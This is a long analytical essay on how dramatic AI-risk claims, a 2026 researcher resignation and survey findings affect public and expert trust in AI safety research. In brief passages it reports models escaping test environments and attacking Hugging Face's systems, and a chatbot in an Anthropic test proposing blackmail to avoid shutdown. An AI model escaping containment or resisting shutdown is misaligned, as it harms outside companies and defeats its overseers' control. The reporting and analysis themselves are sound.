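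This study has the advantage of real groups and real news coverage, but the link it found may not be causal. Someone who starts following climate news will probably hear more about Just Stop Oil and may warm to Friends of the Earth for other reasons. The annual UN climate summit also took place between the two surveys and generated plenty of other climate news.

Studies of other real events have mixed results. Dasch and colleagues cite research finding that violent protests in the 1960s led more white Americans to vote Republican, and that Green parties received fewer votes near places where activists had sabotaged property. They also cite an estimate that conservatives living near protests that were partly violent and partly peaceful became more supportive of the Black Lives Matter movement's main policy goals in 2020. These studies mostly measured votes or support for a whole movement,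 so they cannot show whether people distinguished its moderate groups from the radical ones.

### German news outlets and their readers

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, followed the effect over several years of German news. They compared a moderate group, Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations, with a radical one, Last Generation, which blocked traffic without warning and committed vandalism. They collected 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from four left-leaning and four right-leaning outlets, and used a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, to rate how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future. On a sample of the texts, the model's ratings matched those of human raters about as closely as the human ratings matched one another.

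Opinions of Fridays for Future were changing anyway during those years, so the team used the change after coverage of Fridays for Future itself as a baseline. They counted only the difference between that change and the change after coverage of Last Generation as a radical flank effect. The table shows how the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future changed with every ten extra articles in the previous 30 days.

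| Comments at | Ten more articles on Last Generation | Ten more articles on Fridays for Future |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | +7% | −10% |
| Right-leaning outlets | −5% | +4% |

Dividing the first column by the second gives the size of the effect:

left-leaning outlets: 1.07 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.19

right-leaning outlets: 0.95 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 0.91

Coverage of the radicals therefore made readers' comments about the moderates relatively more favourable at left-leaning outlets and less favourable at right-leaning ones, as if contrast had outweighed assimilation among left-leaning readers and the reverse had happened among right-leaning ones. In the journalists' own articles, the effect was positive at both kinds of outlet because their tone towards Fridays for Future became less favourable after a lot of coverage of that group but held steady after coverage of Last Generation. Mayrhofer and colleagues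 think repeated coverage of the same moderate group may cause fatigue.

None of these gains lasted. Neither the arrival of Last Generation nor its total coverage in news articles reliably changed the long-term trend in support for Fridays for Future. In comments at left-leaning outlets, the effect turned negative over the long run. The odds of a more favourable comment rose by 14% for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future but by only 7% for every 100 about Last Generation. The team had also expected anger at the radicals to push people towards the moderates. Texts about Last Generation did contain more anger, but that anger did not explain the effect.

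Comments are a poor guide to what most readers think. Even at left-leaning outlets, 60% of comments were unfavourable to Fridays for Future, compared with 88% at right-leaning outlets. Most of the comments came from a few outlets, and some may have come from automated accounts. A change in the comments does not prove that anyone changed their mind, because an article about a road blockade may attract different commenters.

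Still, the split between left and right needs explaining, because Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics helped moderates about equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Participants in that study read a neutral description of the moderate group. Readers of right-leaning German outlets, however, more often read reports that made climate activists sound like criminals, and many had a low opinion of Fridays for Future before Last Generation existed.

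### How opponents can undo the contrast

Contrast works only if the audience sees two separate groups. Simpson and colleagues point out that a movement's opponents can try to convince the public that the radicals and moderates are one group or close allies. If they succeed, the moderates may gain less, or even lose support. The experiments did not test this, because nobody in them tried to link the two groups. The moderates also did not criticise the radicals, though doing so might have strengthened the contrast.

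The climate experiment still showed a trace of assimilation. Radical tactics led participants to think that other people supported the moderate group more. Once Simpson and colleagues controlled for this, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. Some of the radicals' bad reputation seems to have spread to the moderates, but other reactions outweighed it. An opponent who kept repeating that the groups were the same might make the overall effect negative.

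A weak man argument also connects moderates to radicals. Sometimes the connection is fair, because the two groups share leaders, money or methods. Sometimes the audience has no separate moderate to prefer, as with *The Limits to Growth*, which made both the careful and the sweeping claims.

### From blocked roads to exaggerated claims

The groups in these studies campaigned about meat, fracking and climate change, not AI. A bigger obstacle to applying the results to a careful AI risk argument is how the researchers measured support. In the experiments by Dasch and colleagues, for example, it meant being willing to join a group's protests, give it money or share posts about it. Whether someone likes a group doesn't determine whether they accept its facts. Nylund's British participants thought less of the activists who blockaded a building, yet became more worried about the problem the activists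 were protesting about.

People also learn little from a disruptive act about whether the movement's factual claims are true, but an ally's failed forecast can be evidence against a careful claim that rests on the same methods. So assimilation may be both more common and more justified after a failed forecast than after a blockade.

Contrast might make a careful claim seem moderate without making it more believable. A researcher who says there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone may sound restrained beside someone who says 99%. But a listener could also conclude from such a wide disagreement that both numbers are guesses.

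The agenda results come closest to the case of an exaggerating ally, since an agenda consists of words. They suggest that a moderate group loses little when another group in its movement makes extreme demands. But a demand to end fossil fuel use within a year can't turn out to be false the way a prediction can, and nobody told the participants that the radical group had been wrong about anything. Nittle counts inflammatory rhetoric among the extreme actions that people tend to find immoral, but the article's examples all involve physical disruption or violence.

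Citations to scientific papers are closer to a measure of belief, and papers related to a retracted one lose citations, which suggests assimilation. But that evidence concerns experts reacting to fraud and error in published research, and the public may react differently to an overconfident forecast.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could first show some people a sober claim by an ally, others an exaggerated claim, and others an exaggerated claim that had already failed. They would then give everyone the same careful finding and ask how likely it was to be true, rather than whether they would join a protest. Waiting a few days between the ally's claim and the finding would test the contrast effect more strictly and better match how people usually come across such claims.

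## How do the press and the public treat the strongest AI claims?

Many people first hear about AI risk through its most dramatic claims. In experiments, such claims made people a little more worried about catastrophe but did not reliably make them less worried about everyday harms. When researchers asked Americans which messages would move them to act, the dramatic claims did poorly. Their effect on trust in researchers who make much more modest claims is less clear. In September 2026, one dramatic warning reached a far larger audience than earlier ones had, and many commentators judged the whole field by a few sentences from that warning.

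### What Jacob Coxon wrote

That month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent about three years helping train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

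Coxon was better placed to make some of his claims than others. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, points out that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies think. Those people could still be wrong about extinction, and Marcus thinks they are. He complains that journalists too rarely separate what Coxon knew from what he was guessing.

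According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's argument was also more specific than the summaries of it. He said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He also said researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

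Some of Coxon's colleagues confirmed his account of what developers believe. Evan Hubinger backed him in the post where he put the chance of extinction above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried. These posts are good evidence that some senior researchers fear extinction. They are weaker evidence of how many do, because colleagues who disagreed had less reason to post. The posts are also little help in judging whether the fear is justified.

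Marks also made a narrower claim that outsiders could check. He wrote that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. In one case, an OpenAI model had escaped during testing and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How "could" became a deadline

Coxon had attributed the belief in possible extinction to other people, and he had written "could". *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial published within days, dropped both qualifications. Its opening presented "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade" as a quotation from Coxon, although his real sentence appeared further down. Even Marcus, who had asked for nuance, wrote a headline denying that AI would kill all humans by 2030, a prediction that was not in Coxon's post.

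Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, explains that predicting human extinction by 2030 takes more than predicting dangerous AI capabilities by then. Someone would also have to deploy those capabilities, and they would have to defeat every safeguard and eliminate humanity by that date. Each of these steps needs its own argument, and a precise year can hide that nobody has supplied one.

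Coxon was partly responsible for this. He chose to mention the end of the decade, and he wrote without hedging that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", so a reader who remembered only the alarm had not badly misunderstood him.

Some critics rejected the extinction claim but accepted a narrower one. The computer scientist Cal Newport, furious with Coxon's colleagues, calls their rhetoric "deranged" in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* and doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But he thinks agents are already dangerous when they have hacking tools, a model whose guardrails the developer has removed, few checks on what they may do, and permission to run for days without supervision. He wants the companies to stop building such agents. Newport still took the summer's incidents seriously despite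 the extinction claim, but a computer scientist is better equipped than most readers to judge the two separately.

### Why this post spread

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with the response to two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about one million. As late as March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) treated the public's loss of interest as a fact to be explained.

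Coxon's argument was not obviously better than the earlier ones, so Lichtenberg points to two other differences. Senior colleagues had publicly agreed with Coxon, and the public had turned against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports the second point. The share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Over the same months, however, the share who expected AI to harm the country did not rise (it was 42% and then 39%, a difference small enough to be chance).

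Luck may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it and then repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. A view on X also does not show that someone read the post.

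Many people suspected a marketing trick, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that commentators widely treated Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher share price. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. That is a good reply to the charge that they invented the danger to sell a product, but they may still find the warnings useful now, and they could be sincere and still be wrong.

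### Coxon beside Ehrlich

The Issues & Insights editorial set Coxon's supposed words beside two older quotations. In one, from 1970, Paul Ehrlich predicted that 100–200 million people a year would starve over the next ten years. The other, which the editorial attributed to the climate activist Greta Thunberg, said that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The editorial then cited President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning about oil, and Issues & Insights said it would worry about AI if it had not heard countless such predictions.

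Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compared Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky before Coxon's post appeared. A week after the editorial, the political scientist John Mueller gave a longer list of examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He recalls statesmen who expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving unavoidably towards nuclear war.

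These lists give readers some reason to start out sceptical, since many confident experts have forecast disasters that never came. They give little reason beyond that, because Ehrlich's mistakes about crops and population have no bearing on what Coxon or Marks said about software. Critics also compile such lists by looking for failures. The editorial mixed different kinds of statement, too. Ehrlich made a flat prediction that failed, but Carter said only that the world "could" use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s, and the five years in the Thunberg quotation were a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not for extinction.

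Doyle, a writer who dislikes what he sees as climate alarmism, admits that he and his readers will have a "natural instinct" to dismiss the AI warnings as more of the same. He resists it because many of the people giving them have "formidable credentials" and have built the systems themselves. But Ehrlich was a Stanford professor, so credentials are a weak defence. By contrast, the science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Both writers judge the speakers, which doesn't help a reader assess a particular experiment, because its reliability depends more on its design than on who ran it.

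### The passage that two critics chose

In November 2026 two sceptical essays quoted the same lines from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In those lines an AI secretly infects the world's cities with biological weapons, and drones then hunt down the survivors. The psychologist Steven Pinker opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) with this scene. He does not reject all concern about AI. The subtitle presents the essay as an explanation of the difference between AI safety and AI doom, and two months earlier, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he accepted that AI's dangers are real but suggested that "doomerism" may be counterproductive.

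*AI 2027*, the scenario Pinker attacked, is among the best-known documents in the field. One of its authors, Scott Alexander, also wrote the essay on weak men and has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Pinker was entitled to attack the scenario at its most vivid point, but that scene comes from only one of its endings, and someone who reads no further will get a strange idea of what most alignment researchers do.

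In the other essay, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) blames cautious writers as well as dramatic ones. He discusses a post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year. Wennerberg thought dry qualifications obscured this startling claim. He thought Hubinger had the reverse problem, mentioning human extinction as if it were a fun fact about his office. When Wennerberg asked about existential-risk activists at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, the audience laughed. These are one blogger's impressions, but they suggest that hedging can also backfire, because readers may not recognize a hedged warning as a warning.

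### "Hoax" and "doomer"

On 14 September, about a week after Coxon's post, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He had moved towards accepting that AI carries some risks, without endorsing the extinction claim or any strict rule. Ronald Reagan had gone further in the 1980s, when he dismissed the idea of limits to growth but still negotiated a binding treaty on the ozone layer.

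The word "doomer" makes it harder to accept one claim about AI risk and reject another. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* shows that opponents no longer use it only for people with a high p(doom). Political campaign groups funded by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump apply it to the AI safety community in general, which they accuse of holding back American progress. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. The word has also become ordinary in journalism, as in *Fortune*'s headline about Coxon's "AI doomer moment".

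People use the label so loosely that it covers both Yudkowsky and a researcher who puts the risk at 2% and studies why models cheat on tests. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that people in the AI industry and allied political groups amplified many of the attacks that followed Coxon's resignation. Johnston also acknowledges that well-funded groups are working hard to spread warnings about AI.

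Some of those groups blur the distinction themselves, because dramatic claims attract viewers. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Drew Spartz, who made a YouTube video about a chatbot that, in a test at Anthropic, had raised blackmail as a possible way to prevent its own shutdown. Few people watched the video until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Scoffing at the title doesn't show a flaw in the experiment, but most people may see only the title.

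### An alleged threat at OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Stop AI and another campaign group, PauseAI, both condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal in its name.

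Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". The researcher Anton Leicht had warned of something similar two months earlier, when he wrote that a popular movement would expose reasonable organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but this is weak evidence that the book influenced the attacker. If it did, that would be a real harm from loud claims, though it would have no bearing on whether the claims are true.

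### What extinction headlines do to belief

Editorials and view counts show that a claim attracted attention, but not whether it changed people's beliefs, made them willing to act, or altered their trust in anyone. A claim can have one of these effects without the others, so it helps to look at studies that measured them separately.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. Many critics share its worry that extinction claims distract the public from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

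Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risks changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third and largest experiment partly to check the results of the first two.

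| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would be serious (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Extinction headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, by about 7% of the length of the scale. Their effect on concern about immediate harms was less consistent. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, only the results in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were statistically significant. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was the fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger experiment. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what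 they had read.

This is fairly strong evidence against a large distraction effect, at least right after people read a few headlines. It doesn't rule out the possibility that editors and politicians will give their limited space and time to extinction even if voters care about both.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied people who heard a loud claim at greater length and in person. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people at Harvard. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, the audience answered an anonymous survey about how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Kestin and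 Soares could match the two answers for 89 people.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from seven broad bands and the median moved from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who described their familiarity with the arguments as expert level, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but only two experts changed their estimates, so chance could easily explain the pattern. People who called themselves experts on the arguments also may not have been AI researchers.

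The study's main result is hard to generalise. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and half of them already put the risk at 40–60% or higher. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much people would have changed their answers after an hour with a critic of the book, or just from being asked the same question twice. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares also co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study. It is still reasonable to conclude that a sweeping claim can persuade interested newcomers when someone defends it at length, and that hearing it did not put this audience off.

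### Which messages move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked about action instead of belief. Most of the team worked for organisations that want stronger AI policy, including the Seismic Foundation, which specialises in communicating AI risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages at random and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

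Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children, and existential risk ranked last overall. The study's abstract puts it last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice of this kind shows only which messages do better than others. An extinction message could finish last and still persuade many people, and nothing in the test suggests that it put anyone off. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, and one odd sentence about AI as a therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health. Different wording might have helped existential risk too. Participants did not have to sign anything either.

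Even so, the result fits other polling. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but their own survey of five countries found that people rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. People can believe a danger is real and still rank it low. The team explains this by suggesting that people avoid thinking about death and engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. They took these ideas from research on other subjects and admit they have no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

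A concrete incident may persuade people when a dramatic warning does not. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. The first script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, many were horrified, and future catastrophes no longer struck them as implausible.

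Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners for such rules may not need the extinction claim. Focus groups are small, though, and Engagious gives no figures for the size of the change. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by adding an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. If the result holds up, a documented event can affect how credible people find a sweeping claim, just as a sweeping claim can affect how credible they find the research beside it.

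### Trust in AI scientists

The best data on trust come from national surveys of American adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Participants rated each group on 13 items, grouped into five factors: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct errors, and benefit to society. AI scientists received the lowest ratings overall. These are the average scores on five of the items, on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

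| Item | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Sharing my values | 3.31 | 3.19 | 2.67 |
| Cutting corners | 3.12 | 2.91 | 2.80 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to perceptions of prudence, particularly the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. AI scientists scored lowest on that item, which also shows their largest gap with climate scientists. But the gap in trustworthiness is almost as large (0.65 points against 0.66), and when AI scientists are compared with scientists in general, it is the larger of the two. AI scientists scored only slightly lower on competence. Americans seem to consider them competent but to doubt that they are careful or on the public's side.

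The surveys give little support for blaming these scores on extinction claims, because they measured opinions at particular moments and did not vary what people had heard. People might instead distrust AI scientists because of lost jobs, deepfakes or the behaviour of technology companies. The category "AI scientists" is also too broad, because it combines people who build powerful models with people who study how those models go wrong. Someone who believes a warning about reckless AI companies should rate "AI scientists" lower on prudence, and might trust alignment researchers more.

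Most of the distrust of AI scientists did not follow party lines, at least before the quarrels over "doomers" and hoaxes in 2026. On the five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but the difference for AI scientists was only 0.28 in 2025, down from 0.48 a year earlier.

Nobody seems to have tested how a dramatic AI claim changes trust in a careful one. Hoes and Gilardi came closest. They showed people headlines about extinction and then asked about narrower risks. The headlines did not reliably make people take those risks less seriously, which is weak evidence against the idea that dramatic claims discredit other claims made beside them. But none of the 19 outcomes they measured was trust in researchers. The predictions in the headlines also had not yet proved false, and participants had no reason to think that the people warning of extinction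 were the same people who had documented the immediate harms.

All these studies also took place before Coxon's post. Annenberg's most recent survey ended in July 2026. Repeating it could show whether Americans have become more worried about AI since then, but not whether they trust AI scientists less, because the 2026 questionnaires included no question about that.

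## How do AI researchers judge alignment work by its loudest advocates?

AI researchers can check the methods of an alignment paper themselves, so they have less need than the public to judge it by the people who promote it. In surveys, most call alignment an important problem and want society to prioritize safety research more. Many also distrust forecasts of extinction, and some distrust the people who make them.

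### Dietterich and Recht

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey about the future of their field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, researchers had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Dietterich pointed out that not every researcher expects this, and he thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

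Dietterich liked some of the survey's questions, and he wanted funders to pay for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit of AI, a description that would fit much alignment research. But he complained that the survey asked how much people should worry, and that most respondents would answer without analysing the risks.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. Other critics distrusted AI Impacts because some of its money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, replied that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction, and that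 her colleagues disagreed among themselves. The funding is a reason to check the questions for bias, and critics can do so because AI Impacts published them.

Ben Recht (2026), another machine learning researcher, was much harsher. In *The Doom Franchise*, he described AI forecasts as successors to *The Limits to Growth* and Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. He argued that apocalyptic groups have existed for a very long time, but that computers now let them present their fears as objective charts and simulations. In his account, *The Limits to Growth* added a computer model to Ehrlich's rough calculations, and AI forecasters likewise extend an exponential curve until it predicts that everyone dies. He sees the same habit in climate activism, though he has more sympathy for it.

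Recht also worries about how such forecasts affect politics. He borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that when experts turn a public decision into numbers, people without technical training lose their say in it. He draws on Daniel Sarewitz's idea that more research rarely settles a political dispute, because each side can always ask for another experiment, and in the end powerful people decide without the science.

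Recht's most original argument is that engineers with enough money can make a prediction come true, and investors are giving AI companies trillions of dollars. He says that scenarios such as *AI 2027* repeat what engineers, executives and investors already say they want to build. "They are design documents, not forecasts," he writes. If the predictions come true, that shows only that the companies carried out their plans, which he finds frightening.

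This is a good reason not to treat a correct forecast of AI progress as proof of the forecaster's insight. But it weakens Recht's comparison with Ehrlich, because nobody in the 1970s was spending trillions of dollars to cause a famine. If companies are spending that much to build superintelligence, a forecast that they will succeed is more plausible than Ehrlich's forecasts were. The argument also applies only to what the companies intend. No company plans for its models to deceive their testers, so anyone who predicted such deception was not repeating a company's plans.

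Recht's summary of the case for doom comes close to a straw man. He presents it as exponential growth in intelligence followed by everyone's death, and leaves out the step Yudkowsky and Soares rely on most, which is that training gives AI systems goals their developers did not intend. He calls people who make the case a "millenarian death cult", but he doesn't discuss any alignment experiments, so even a reader who accepts his whole essay has no reason to doubt those experiments.

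### How 5% and 3% can both be right

Dietterich did not take part in the AI Impacts survey, but 2,778 researchers did, about 15% of those it reached. Grace and her colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey randomly assigned most respondents one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| What would cause it | Median | Mean |
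|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Half of the people who saw the first question therefore gave a probability of 5% or more. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. But its median was twice as high, perhaps because the wording gave respondents a specific disaster to picture.

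Grace and colleagues consider the answers mostly consistent but warn that small changes in wording can have large effects. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked.

Journalists have sometimes overlooked how many people answered a survey question and what period it covered. In September, Fortune (2026) described Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% as close to the 10% that researchers had given in the 2022 edition of the survey. But only 162 people had answered that question, and it set no time limit, whereas Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade.

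O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) thought that asking for probabilities hid the variety of researchers' concerns. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed 4,260 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), asking them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three.

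| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The two surveys are consistent. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as their greatest worry, because misinformation is already happening. If every researcher answered this way, the AI Impacts median would be 5% and the UCL figure for existential risk would be zero.

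The two surveys got similar answers to similar questions. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven possible scenarios deserved, and the spread of false information ranked first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Both groups of respondents were fairly optimistic. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and in the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

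The 3% also depends on how the UCL team divided up the answers. Its full list has separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives:

3.4% + 4.0% + 2.0% + 1.6% + 1.0% = 12%

The true share is probably a little lower, since one answer could count in several categories. But someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a virus would probably be counted under malicious use, which this total leaves out.

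Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, summarizes the survey in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because people can be concerned about a danger that is not their greatest worry. Karanam also acknowledges that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

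Wording may not explain the whole difference. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, far more than most people expect from misinformation. Someone who reached that estimate carefully might well name extinction first. Either people don't worry in proportion to expected harm, or many of the 5% answers were quick guesses, as Dietterich suspected.

The UCL team blames prominent speakers for giving the public a distorted picture. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), its first report on the survey, said that researchers' varied opinions were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). More respondents named hype as their greatest worry than named existential risk, but hype here includes exaggerated promises about AI as well as exaggerated fears. Only about 5% of the people the team invited completed the survey. Both surveys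 took place well before the security incidents of 2026, which may have changed researchers' minds.

### Experts who do not know the arguments

Some AI experts have opinions about alignment research without knowing much about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. Many arguments about AI takeover rely heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Yet 63% of the experts had never heard of this idea or knew only its name, and a third said the same about the alignment problem.

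Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have thought that people overstate the risks but that researchers should still be concerned about them.

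Experts who knew the field better tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, and that cartoonish public versions of the argument, like the *Terminator* films, may be partly to blame.

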